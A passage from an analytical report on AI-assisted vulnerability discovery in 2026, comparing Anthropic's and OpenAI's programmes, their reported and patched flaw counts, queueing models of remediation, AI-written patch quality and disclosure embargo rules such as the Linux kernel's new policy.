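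Anthropic reported that by 22 May the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them that severe. Outsiders can't check these totals because the partners keep the details private until users have installed the patches.

Anthropic reported that in the open-source search, the model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real flaws and 62.4% deserved the serious rating. From the second percentage, Anthropic projected that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 were serious flaws. It had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Another 827 confirmed serious flaws had not yet been reported.

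Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for the open-source search on a dashboard, last updated on 2 November. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has tracked the project since it began. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded the number of candidates and patches from the late-August update. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) has the number of reviews from the same update, and SecurityWeek has it for May. These totals include flaws of every severity:

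| | 22 May | 26 August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 5,008 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 421 | 629 |

By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities across 680 projects, and maintainers had patched 629 of them, or 12%. Anthropic had sent nearly two thirds of the 5,087 to maintainers without an independent check, so some of those are presumably false alarms.

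In June, Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report its backlog at the pace of its first two months. The backlog has grown since. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic added about 91 candidates a day and reported about 21. (It later removed some duplicates from the number of reports, so the true pace was somewhat faster.)

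Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that a shortage of people to validate findings is holding the work back. It announces OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects free periodic scans by Anthropic's strongest models and leaves maintainers to validate the findings.

A much larger number for the partners came out on 6 October with Anthropic's post *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and that Anthropic's open-source scanning had added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these had so far been rated serious. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) rounds the total to "more than 100,000".

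The 129,000 comes from a survey that only some of the partners answered, so Anthropic calls it a likely undercount and expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. That extrapolation seems bold, because the partners who answered may well be the ones who had found the most flaws. May's count of ten thousand included only serious flaws, so it is better compared with the 33,000 than with the 129,000. That comparison implies that the number of serious flaws roughly tripled while the number of partners grew from about 50 to about 200.

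None of these totals shows how many flaws were fixed. Two days after announcing the 129,000, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the partners had found many vulnerabilities but that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk".

### OpenAI's Daybreak and Patch the Planet

OpenAI's programme is called Daybreak. As of June 2026, it included a scanning tool called Codex Security, a partner scheme and GPT-5.5-Cyber, then the company's most capable model for defensive work, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026). That month, OpenAI also started Patch the Planet, the part of Daybreak for open-source software, with Trail of Bits, a security firm that had come second in DARPA's contest.

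OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a program that involves people much earlier than Glasswing does. Engineers first ask the maintainers where help would be most useful, then search that code with the model. A Trail of Bits engineer reproduces every finding, checks it against the project's own security rules, removes duplicates and reassesses the severity before any maintainer sees it. The engineers also write patches. One of their methods is to extract the pattern behind each of a project's past CVEs and search for the same mistake elsewhere in the code.

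The first week covered 19 projects and produced hundreds of bugs, 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). By the time of a later, undated tally covering 72 codebases, Trail of Bits' engineers had reported 2,055 issues and written patches for 679, and maintainers had accepted 472 of those patches. Maintainers had therefore accepted fixes for 23% of the reported issues, about twice Anthropic's 12%. Having engineers write the patches probably helps, but the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. Trail of Bits counts "issues", which may include bugs that are no use to an attacker, and maintainers have had different lengths of time to act on its reports and Anthropic's.

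OpenAI's own researchers have also searched widely used systems for flaws. GPT-5.5-Cyber flagged hundreds of problems in the Linux kernel and automatically produced 24 exploits that give an ordinary user greater control of the machine. The researchers confirmed 34 vulnerabilities in FreeBSD. They reported five exploitable flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and found more than ten in Apple's Safari in about a week. In OpenBSD, where Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in the network code, OpenAI's models found a 23-year-old flaw in a different part of the kernel.

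Comments from maintainers suggest that one AI search can miss flaws that another will find. One maintainer wrote to Trail of Bits that "countless people" had run AI audits on the project's code that year, and that Patch the Planet still found nine new vulnerabilities in four days. Another said that some of the bugs Patch the Planet found had survived several security audits and an extensive search by language models. Trail of Bits chose which comments to publish, so these are presumably among its better results. Even so, defenders can't be sure that a thief would find nothing in code they have already scanned with AI.

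### Firefox

Firefox is about the most favourable case for defenders. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 after scanning it with Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, that is more than ten times as many as Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, so the older model found at most about 27.

The number is unusually reliable because it counts flaws that Mozilla has removed. Mozilla owns the code, has engineers who know it well, and ships the fixes in a browser that mostly updates itself. If someone had stolen Mythos Preview and found the same 271 flaws, those flaws would have been nearly useless soon after the release, except against people who hadn't updated.

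Firefox still had exploitable flaws after the 271 fixes. OpenAI staff testing GPT-5.5 found one (CVE-2026-8390) in the browser's handling of WebAssembly, a format for running fast programs inside web pages. Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a May contest that awards researchers prizes for breaking into fully updated products. OpenAI reports that five of the six teams entered against Firefox withdrew because of the patch, and that nobody demonstrated a successful Firefox exploit there.

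If OpenAI is right about why the teams withdrew, up to five of them had built their attacks on the same flaw, which GPT-5.5 had also found, and one patch made all of those attacks useless. The argument about stolen weights predicts so much overlap when many searchers concentrate on one product. But contestants, like bounty hunters, look for the quickest usable flaw, which a spy agency need not do.

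The case casts doubt on any claim that Mythos Preview had removed all of Firefox's flaws. Either the model's scan missed the WebAssembly flaw or a programmer added it afterwards. In both cases, someone using a different model found a usable flaw within weeks of the big clean-up.

### Why the totals disagree

In November, VulnCheck counted 442 CVEs that it could attribute to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the 93,450 published so far that year. It compared this with the 37,966 findings and 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger and called the result "a staggering failure". Anthropic's dashboard, updated a week earlier, lists 629 fixes, and its October post gives 129,000 verified flaws. These figures can all be correct because they count different things.

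Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. Counting all 37,966 candidates as discoveries therefore makes the record look better than it is, while counting them all as flaws that should have been fixed by now makes it look worse. Poireault (2026) mixes up the denominators in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writing that Anthropic had reported 4,866 of 5,276 valid ledger entries, or almost 13%. The 4,866 entries are 92% of the valid entries and almost 13% of all candidates.

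The two sets of figures from May differ because they cover different severities. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches across all severities. The better-known figures, 75 patches out of 530 reports, cover only serious flaws. Severity ratings also depend on who gives them. Garrity found that, among flaws both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

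The CVE count leaves out most of what the partners did. A company that repairs its own cloud service has no customers who need to install the fix, and it usually publishes no CVE. Mozilla customarily groups memory errors found by its own developers under a few shared CVEs, so the 271 fixes in Firefox 150 don't correspond to 271 CVEs. If each fix had its own CVE, Firefox 150 alone would account for well over half of VulnCheck's 442. A single finding can also have more than one CVE, as one FreeBSD finding on the dashboard does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports more than 18,000 fixes in Anthropic's internal systems, none of them part of the open-source count.

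The difference between 217 and 629 fixes is harder to explain. Both numbers describe the open-source search on 2 November. The 629 comes from the dashboard, which counts every patch Anthropic knows about. The 217 is VulnCheck's count of entries marked as fixed in the ledger, where Anthropic publishes each finding when its private period ends. Some delay is normal, since Anthropic's policy was to wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. But the dashboard already had 421 patches in late August, and the 45 days had passed for all of them by mid-October, yet the ledger still had only 217 fixes in November. Anthropic admitted that month, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), that some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still not public, but that concerns overdue reports and doesn't explain why patched flaws are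 missing from the ledger.

VulnCheck also concluded that defenders had fixed only 15 more flaws between its September and November updates. This is probably wrong, because the figure comes from the slow ledger. The dashboard's count of patches rose by 208 over about the same period.

A second mistake was VulnCheck's assumption that the roughly 1,650 ledger entries marked as duplicates were flaws that outsiders had also found. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck's 4.4% duplicate rate, which is a share of all 37,966 candidates, therefore mostly reflects Anthropic finding the same bug twice and doesn't measure overlap between Anthropic and other defenders. After merging these entries, Anthropic lowered its count of reported flaws.

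Garrity's September analysis provides better evidence that other people are finding the same flaws. It identified 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The ledger had 202 fixed flaws at the time, so if all 18 were among them, others had found about 9% before Anthropic reported them. This is probably an underestimate, since it misses flaws that others had found but not yet fixed. In November, Anthropic wrote that it was seeing more rediscovery as models improved, but gave no figure.

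VulnCheck has better grounds for doubting the dashboard's true positive rate, the share of reviewed candidates that turn out to be real. The rate rose from 91.4% in late August to 94.2% in November. Over that period, the number of reviewed candidates rose by 1,368 and confirmed flaws by 1,433. New reviews alone can't produce more confirmations than there were reviews, so Anthropic must also have reclassified or removed some older findings. The higher rate therefore isn't evidence that the models had become more accurate.

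The rate also counts bugs that the maintainers already knew about or don't intend to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published OSS Scanner reports by early November. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. This result doesn't refute the 94.2% rate, because those reports had skipped human review and curl is among the most thoroughly searched programs. But it suggests that the reviewed candidates are a poor guide to the quality of the other candidates, which number about 31,000.

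Bruce Schneier objects that outsiders have to take too much on trust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, published in June, Schneier (2026) wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. He also disputed that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, though this is hard to establish without the data he wanted to see.

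Anthropic partly addresses this with cryptographic commitments. For each ledger entry it publishes a hash, a short string computed from the finding's full description, location and steps to reproduce it. Once the details are public, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't altered them, but the hash doesn't show that the finding is real or serious. The ledger had only 7,349 entries in November, and the survey is the only source for the 129,000 flaws at partners.

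### What the counts reveal about a thief's stock

Mythos Preview would be more useful to a thief if many of the flaws it can find were still unpatched. In the open-source projects that Anthropic has scanned, nearly all of those flaws were probably unpatched in early November. If 90% of the candidate flaws are real, Anthropic's models had found about 34,000 by then, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629 of them, or less than 2%.

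Both numbers in that calculation are uncertain. The security firms review the most serious-looking candidates first, so the unreviewed ones may contain more false alarms. Maintainers may also have fixed many flaws without Anthropic noticing. But even if only half the candidates are real and maintainers have fixed three times as many as Anthropic knows about, the share fixed is still only about 10%. In the formula for what a thief keeps, *r* could be quite high for someone who repeats Anthropic's search, since Anthropic has already listed many of the same flaws. But the thief would still lose little, because *s*, the chance that a fix has shipped, is so low.

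Maintainers are patching serious flaws, the ones a thief wants most, faster than less serious ones. By May, they had patched 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported. Subtracting these from the totals for all severities leaves 22 patches for 1,066 less serious flaws, or 2%. A thief would therefore lose a larger share of the flaws' total value than of their number, though probably still a modest share.

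Results can be very different when the software's owner does the searching. Mozilla fixed the flaws it counted, and Microsoft repaired 75% of the serious defects in the Windows kernel tests within nine months. A thief would learn almost nothing about the prospects against a particular target from an average over all software.

The published totals also can't show how many flaws nobody has found yet. Capture-recapture could estimate that number from the overlap between two searchers' lists. Anthropic and OpenAI could compare theirs, since both have searched Linux, FreeBSD and curl. Matching OpenAI's 34 confirmed FreeBSD flaws against Anthropic's list would show how often two different models find the same flaws in a hard, heavily used target. Outsiders can't make this comparison with the ledger because each hash covers Anthropic's own wording, so a second finder's description of the same flaw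 would produce a different hash.

Anthropic added about 33 candidates a day between May and late August, and about 174 a day from then until November. This increase does not show that the supply of flaws is endless, because Anthropic had also released stronger models, and the number of projects to which it had reported flaws more than doubled between May and November. To test whether flaws are running low, someone would have to scan the same code repeatedly with the same effort and see whether the yield falls.

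OpenAI's work on Chrome is more informative about newly written code than any of these totals. Three of the five V8 flaws its researchers reported were only days old when Chrome's developers fixed them. To use one of those three, a thief would have had to find it, write an exploit and attack within the same few days.

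## From a confirmed flaw to a written fix

In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that the pace of software security used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws, but now depends on how quickly they can verify, report and patch them. In the formula for what a thief keeps, these last three steps determine *s*, the chance that a fix ships for a flaw defenders have found.

### The work between a finding and a release

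Someone first has to reproduce the flaw, usually by running the program on an input that makes it misbehave. AI now does most of this. According to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026), building a working demonstration used to be a very complicated part of reporting a flaw, and now takes "a prompt or two".

The next step is to rate the flaw's severity, which determines how soon anyone works on it. Models do this badly. Stenberg finds that models often can't tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, though he says the same of human reporters. Claude rates far more of its findings as serious than maintainers do, so maintainers who relied on its ratings would often work on the wrong flaws first.

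The finder then checks whether a fix already exists and writes to the maintainers. AI-written reports take longer to understand than they should because they are repetitive and run to hundreds of lines. A maintainer writes a patch or corrects a suggested one, somebody reviews it and runs the project's tests, and the project releases a new version. Models can help with all of these tasks, but a person usually still decides whether to accept the change.

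Findings pile up at two slow steps, reporting flaws to maintainers and patching them. By 2 November, according to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of the findings from Anthropic's open-source search, but only 1,862 of those had gone to maintainers. Some of the other 4,100 or so are duplicates, and many of the rest are waiting for someone to report them. Across all reports, including those Anthropic sent without an outside check, maintainers had replied to 3,635 and patched 629, so at least 3,000 had a reply but no known patch.

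Maintainers' time now seems to limit the number of fixes. Since late May, Anthropic has sent about 21 reports a day, and maintainers have patched about 3 a day. Anthropic calls human review the rate-limiting step, and it does limit the number of reports, but faster review would mostly make the maintainers' queue longer.

The reports have also become harder to dismiss. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described maintainers' inboxes filling with AI-written reports that lacked detail and didn't identify real errors. Stenberg says such reports had practically disappeared from curl by spring. The project has since received hundreds of vulnerability reports, all written with some help from AI. These are typically accurate, so maintainers usually have to fix a bug rather than just close the report.

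### Companies and volunteers

Claude Security is Anthropic's scanning tool for businesses. In its first three weeks, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. By the end of those three weeks, in May, maintainers had patched 97 flaws found in the open-source search.

Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that companies were fixing their own code. Their engineers can change the program without reporting the flaw privately to another organisation or waiting for a volunteer to find time. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a tool that rates its confidence in each finding, explains how to reproduce it and writes instructions for a patch, which the user can open in a coding assistant. Microsoft shows findings from its Codename MDASH system as alerts on the pages where engineers already review code, and a finding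 can hold up a build. TNW (2026) reports that a person must still approve every Claude Security patch.

Anthropic's announcement does not list the severity of the 2,100 flaws, and customers may have begun with the easy ones. But large vendors also seem to be keeping up. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

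Volunteers have had a harder time. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow its reports because they needed more time to design patches. Anthropic gives the average time to patch a serious flaw as two weeks, but that average presumably covers only the one in seven reported serious flaws that maintainers had patched by then. It will rise as they patch the slower cases.

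One remedy is to send maintainers far fewer reports. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. This saves maintainers work, but any real flaws among the discarded findings stay unfixed, and someone with a stolen model could find them too.

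Anthropic has also put $35 million of credits into a fund for open-source security, according to TNW. The grants cover patching, automated tools for scanning and patching, and designs that prevent whole classes of attack. Credits should help most with work a model can do, so they may help less on a project whose two maintainers have no time for review.

### OSS Scanner and curl

Anthropic's OSS Scanner, launched on 8 October, sends the model's findings, without human review, to projects that sign up. Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, argues that this solves Anthropic's problem but solves the maintainers' only if they have the time. Anthropic partly concedes this in its own *OSS Scanner*, which says the service is for established projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

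curl is such a project. It joined at the end of October, and on 5 November it received an automated email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low severity, plus 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg published the 45 as separate issues over several days to spare the team. The count by VulnCheck, with 19 rejections among 34 reports, dates from 9 November.

Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the full result nine days later:

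| curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

VulnCheck counted six confirmed vulnerabilities, so the maintainers seem to have downgraded at least one since. They have deliberately raised their standard for calling something a vulnerability, which lowers the count. Even so, 80% of these reports described ordinary bugs, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in the year.

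The final tally mostly supports Anthropic's true positive rate of 94.2%, which includes real bugs that maintainers don't treat as security problems. At curl, 41 of 45 findings (91%) were real bugs, but only 11% were vulnerabilities.

A thief who ran the same scan on curl would therefore have found five minor flaws, all of which the maintainers now know about. Stenberg also thinks somebody else would probably have found and reported the 45 problems if curl hadn't signed up. Stolen weights look nearly worthless against software this well searched, at least if the thief searches no harder than OSS Scanner did.

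Curl's maintainers had to find this out themselves. They had 41 bugs to deal with and had not yet addressed 11 of the findings by 18 November. Many were bugs that no user had ever encountered. Stenberg writes that curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

### When faster finding makes the queue longer

Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, treats repair as a queue, like customers waiting at a counter. Flaws join the queue when someone finds them and leave when someone fixes them. The number joining each week is:

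arrivals = θ × k × λ × U

*U* is the number of hidden flaws, λ is the share of them that searchers would find in a week without AI, *k* is how many times faster AI makes the search, and θ is the fraction of findings that need action. Repairers can handle at most μ flaws a week. The queue of flaws awaiting repair stays bounded only if, on average over the long run, fewer than μ arrive each week.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project has 1,000 hidden flaws, its programmers add 10 more each week, searchers find 1% of the hidden flaws each week, and every finding needs action. Searchers then find 10 flaws a week, and maintainers who can fix 12 a week keep up. The queue starts to grow once *k* exceeds 12 / 10, or 1.2, which means a search more than 20% faster.

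If a new model makes the search five times faster, 50 flaws arrive in the first week, and 38 of them have to wait because the maintainers can fix only 12 a week. Fewer arrive each week as fewer hidden flaws remain. The queue peaks at about 640 after 60 weeks, when a newly found flaw waits about a year for its fix. It takes nearly eight years to clear, because by then 10 flaws still arrive each week, only two fewer than the maintainers can fix. If the maintainers could fix 24 a week, the queue would peak at about 230 and clear in about a year.

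After 60 weeks of the faster search, with the original repair rate, 240 flaws are still hidden and 640 are in the queue. That makes 880 open flaws, down from 1,000 at the start. The total falls by 2 a week because maintainers fix 2 more flaws than programmers add, and a better search can't speed this up while maintainers have a backlog. A thief with a good enough model can exploit both hidden and queued flaws, so although defenders have raised *r* from almost nothing to 73%, they have reduced the thief's stock by only 12%.

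The example assumes that maintainers take flaws in order. They would do much better to fix the dangerous ones first, but Faghani's model includes a reason why overload makes this harder. Sorting also takes time, and when more findings arrive than people can sort, serious flaws wait behind trivial ones. In the model, the quality of sorting is 1 up to full capacity and then falls as:

1 / (1 + γ × (load − 1))

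Load is the number of findings that arrive divided by the number people can sort, and γ sets how much overload lowers quality. When γ is 1 and load is 2, quality falls to one half, which doubles the modeled danger of each unfixed flaw.

Faghani also simulated 260 connected systems, with AI making the search eight times faster. Doubling repair capacity cut the average backlog per system from about 0.9 flaws to 0.3. In a network built around a few hubs, doubling repair capacity gave a lower risk score (0.66) than dividing up the network (0.83), although Faghani claims in the abstract that dividing such networks can limit an intruder's spread better than faster repair. Nobody has fitted the parameters to a real organisation, so the simulation is better evidence that overload can matter than of how much it matters.

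At the rates in Anthropic's open-source search, 21 reports and 3 patches a day, the overall queue is stable only if fewer than about 15% of reports need a patch. By curl's standard for a vulnerability, the share was 11%. But fewer people have searched the code of other projects, and most of their maintainers probably want to fix ordinary bugs too.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* describes the calmer period after the surge. Programmers create flaws at a steady rate, and defenders eventually find every one, so the number joining the queue each week equals the number created, however fast the search is. The average time from a flaw's creation to its patch is then:

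1 / δ + 1 / (μ − c)

δ is the chance per week that defenders find a given flaw, and *c* is the number of flaws created per week. (The paper uses other letters.) In the invented project, defenders using the slow search take 100 weeks to find a flaw and half a week to fix it. The fast search cuts the time to find a flaw to 20 weeks but doesn't change the time to fix it, which is a large improvement for defenders who get through the surge.

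Finding and fixing are separate bottlenecks because the total time is the sum of a search term and a repair term. If AI coding tools led programmers to create 11.9 flaws a week instead of 10, the repair term would rise from half a week to 10 weeks, and faster searching could not bring the total below that. In the project as it stands, hiring more maintainers would save at most half a week. The paper proves that, when the sum of δ and μ is fixed, the best split makes δ equal to the spare repair capacity, μ − *c*.

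The paper's main result is that when attackers attract more attackers, and their numbers grow faster than either δ or μ − *c*, the expected number of attacks per flaw has no upper limit. This happens because a few flaws stay open for a very long time and attract huge numbers of attackers. A thief who keeps a flaw secret attracts no other attackers, so this threshold matters more for public flaws. The average time to a patch matters to the thief whether the flaw is secret or public.

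### Whether AI can write the fixes

More repair capacity would help in both models, and AI could supply it. Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an agent that repairs code, in October 2025, and OpenAI's security agent Aardvark also produces patches. A useful patch has to fix the flaw without breaking the program, which is harder than it sounds.

*Why LLMs Fail* (Al-Maamari, 2026) tested 319 AI-written patches for 64 flaws in Java programs. Each patch had to compile, stop a known attack and pass the program's own tests. Only 24.8% did all three, while 51.4% failed on both security and function. Most failed patches were valid code that applied the wrong repair. The success rate was 45% for infinite loops and zero for missing checks on input. The study came out before Mythos Preview, and stronger models probably do better. In DARPA's contest, the finalists' systems patched 43 of the 54 planted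 flaws they had found.

The success rate matters because people have to check the patches. Suppose a maintainer needs eight hours to write and test a fix, and two hours to check one that a model wrote. If a quarter of the model's patches are right, checking each one and rewriting the failures takes an average of 2 + 0.75 × 8 = 8 hours per flaw, so the model saves no time. If 70% are right, the average falls to 4.4 hours, and the maintainer can fix almost twice as many flaws. At curl, some of the patches Anthropic's model suggested were almost exactly what the code needed, but more often a person had to work out the fix from the report.

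A patch can also pass every test without fixing the cause of the flaw. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes Kumushi, a patching agent that gathers evidence about which code is at fault and then directs the model there. In the paper's tests on 178 flaws in C and C++ programs, Kumushi did about as well as a leading commercial coding agent when software graded the patches. Human experts, however, judged that Kumushi fixed the real cause more often and produced fewer superficial patches. Scores from automated tests, including Al-Maamari's 24.8%, may therefore be somewhat too high. According to the paper, human developers also frequently fix a symptom instead of the cause, even when they know the code well.

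A patch based on the model's report in Vidoc's wolfSSL test would have been superficial in the same way. At curl, the one completely wrong report recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the flaw the report described.

A superficial fix barely hinders the thief, so *s* should count only patches that remove the cause of a flaw. In the first worked example, *s* was 0.5 and the thief kept 79% of the value. If one in five of those fixes left the cause in place, *s* would be 0.4 and the thief would keep 83%. The thief could keep even more, because a published patch shows where the flaw was, and a thief could use a stolen model that is good at reading patches to look for a way around a weak one.

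## Disclosure rules when many people find the same flaw at once

In coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and keeps it secret during an embargo. Anthropic said in May 2026 that the embargo customarily lasts up to 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner.

The deadline pushes the software's maker to fix a flaw it could otherwise leave open for years. The wait after a patch gives users time to install it before attackers get a full description of the flaw. Both periods rest on the assumption that hardly anyone else knows about the flaw. If an attacker has already found it, secrecy mainly stops the owners of vulnerable machines from protecting themselves.

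### How long secrecy is worth keeping

Suppose that on each day of the embargo there is the same chance, *p*, that somebody else finds the flaw. The chance that at least one other party has found it within *t* days is then:

1 − (1 − p)^t

| Daily chance of rediscovery | Within 7 days | Within 30 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| 1% | 7% | 26% | 60% |
| 3% | 19% | 60% | 94% |

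The first row is roughly what the 6.9-year average life of RAND's secret exploits implies. The middle row is invented. The last row is a rough guess for the Linux kernel in 2026. A daily chance of 3% gives a 14% chance of a duplicate within five days, which fits the maintainers' accounts of duplicate reports.

If rediscovery becomes three times as fast, the embargo has to shrink from 90 days to 30 to keep the risk the same. If the rediscovery rate rose 25-fold, from 0.04% to 1% a day, the embargo would have to be less than four days, which is too short for most maintainers to write a fix.

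Most second finders are probably other defenders, though. If one in five is an attacker and the daily chance of rediscovery is 3%, the chance that an attacker has found the flaw is about 17% by day 30 and 42% by day 90. Publishing the flaw without a fix reveals it to every attacker. Suppose publication lets 30% of owners protect themselves, perhaps by switching off the faulty feature, and leaves the other 70% exposed. Even if one attacker with a secret flaw did as much damage as all attackers together, secrecy would be worse than publication only once the chance that an attacker had the flaw passed 70%. On these invented numbers, rediscovery alone doesn't justify publishing an unfixed flaw after 30 or even 90 days. The case for a shorter deadline depends mostly on whether it speeds up the fix.

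Using a single rediscovery rate for all flaws also hides how much less likely other people are to find the hard ones before publication. If half of 100 flaws are easy to find, with a 5% daily chance of rediscovery, and half are hard, with a 0.04% chance, then after 30 days other people will have found about 39 of the easy ones and at most one or two of the hard ones. A finder who then publishes all 100 reveals about 60 flaws that nobody else had found, about 49 of them hard.

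### The Linux kernel's rule

Linux kernel developers have responded to rediscovery by dropping most of the secrecy. The new rules came with Linux 7.1, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. The kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page tells anyone who used AI to identify a bug that "you must treat it as public". The reporter should not publish the reproducer, the code that triggers the bug, but should mention that it exists so that maintainers can ask for it privately.

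The private security list is still for urgent bugs that are easy to exploit, threaten many users, and give an attacker a capability they should not have on a correctly configured production system. People who are unsure whether a bug qualifies should report it privately. Reporters could already take flaws directly to a public list if anyone could find them with a widely available scanner, and Tarreau's patch added AI tools to that exception.

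In practice the rule is a little less open than it sounds. According to the same page, AI assistants should send the patch to the maintainers and the public list, but send the report and the reproducer only to the maintainers. Outsiders would then see the fix without the explanation, although a capable model can often work out the flaw from the fix.

Linux kernel developers did not offer a 90-day embargo even before the AI rule. They release fixes for publicly known bugs immediately. If a bug is still secret, they will hold back a finished fix for up to 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases, and only so that others can test it and coordinate large rollouts. Kernel documentation from before the AI rule sets the same limits, so the rule changes which flaws get an embargo but not how long it lasts.

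Linus Torvalds defended the rule in the discussion of Tarreau's draft, arguing that a bug found with more or less standard AI tools is by definition not secret, and that keeping such bugs private only makes them harder to deal with. The documentation adds that closed discussions are less likely to produce the best fix, because fewer people can test it or point out uses that it would break. If that is right, publicity raises *s*, the chance that a fix ships, as well as speeding up the work.

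Tarreau thought Torvalds was only "99.9%" right. He had found bugs with these tools and knew that luck and how one uses the tool matter a lot, so a reporter could occasionally find a bug that nobody else had found. But he had also seen up to three reports of the same issue within two days, and he didn't know how to word an exception for such rare finds that most reporters wouldn't claim.

Greg Kroah-Hartman supported Torvalds, also arguing that AI companies feed a model's output back into later training or at least monitor it, so the finding is no longer private. This doesn't apply to a model that someone runs on their own machines, as a thief would. Some of the duplicates are also weaker evidence against embargoes than they look, because people rediscovered the bug after its fix was public. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes his complaint that people spend their time telling reporters that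 a bug "was already fixed a week/month ago".

In the thread on Tarreau's draft, Joshua Peisach objected that a bug is public only in theory until someone looks for it, and that immediate disclosure draws attention to something few people knew. His example was the Dirty Frag flaw, which was published with its own website but no patch or CVE after someone reportedly broke the embargo. System owners could protect themselves by disabling a module, but Peisach thought the publicity still created more opportunity for attacks. He asked whether the rule could at least be temporary, since a codebase contains a finite number of bugs.

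Torvalds's original wording exempted bugs that took special hardware or "nation-state level efforts" to find. The published rule has no such exception and covers any bug found with AI help. That suits bugs that hundreds of people can find with the same subscription, but not those that only the strongest closed model can find, because publishing them early tells attackers with free models about flaws they couldn't have found themselves.

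### Anthropic's 30 days and Google's 90

Anthropic will keep embargoes but shorten them for reports it sends from 1 January 2027. Zorz (2026) compares the old and new periods in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. Project Zero, Google's team that looks for software flaws, still allowed 90 days as of June 2026 under its *90+30 policy*.

| | Anthropic until the end of 2026 | Anthropic from January 2027 | Google Project Zero |
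|---|---|---|---|
| High or critical severity, no patch | 90 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| Lower severity, no patch | 90 days | 45 days | 90 days |
| Wait after a patch before full details | 45 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Flaw that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic gives two reasons. The old periods assumed that people write fixes at human speed and that a second discovery was unlikely, and it thinks neither is still true. The second reason has better support. Models help with fixes, but by early November maintainers had patched only 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported, so the time volunteers need to write a fix hasn't fallen by two thirds.

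Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* extends the deadline by 14 days if the maintainer is making progress and asks for more time. The company will negotiate a separate timetable for critical infrastructure and for flaws in an internet standard. If Anthropic and the maintainer disagree about severity, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating. Maintainers rate far fewer of the findings as serious than Claude does, so many flaws that Claude rates as serious will get 45 days.

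The new periods also don't cover AI findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, and Zorz notes that Anthropic did not say which deadline applies to them. This could be a large gap, because Anthropic's dashboard shows that nearly two thirds of its reports by early November had gone to maintainers without an outside firm checking them. If those count as unreviewed, the 30-day and 45-day limits would have applied to little more than a third of the reports.

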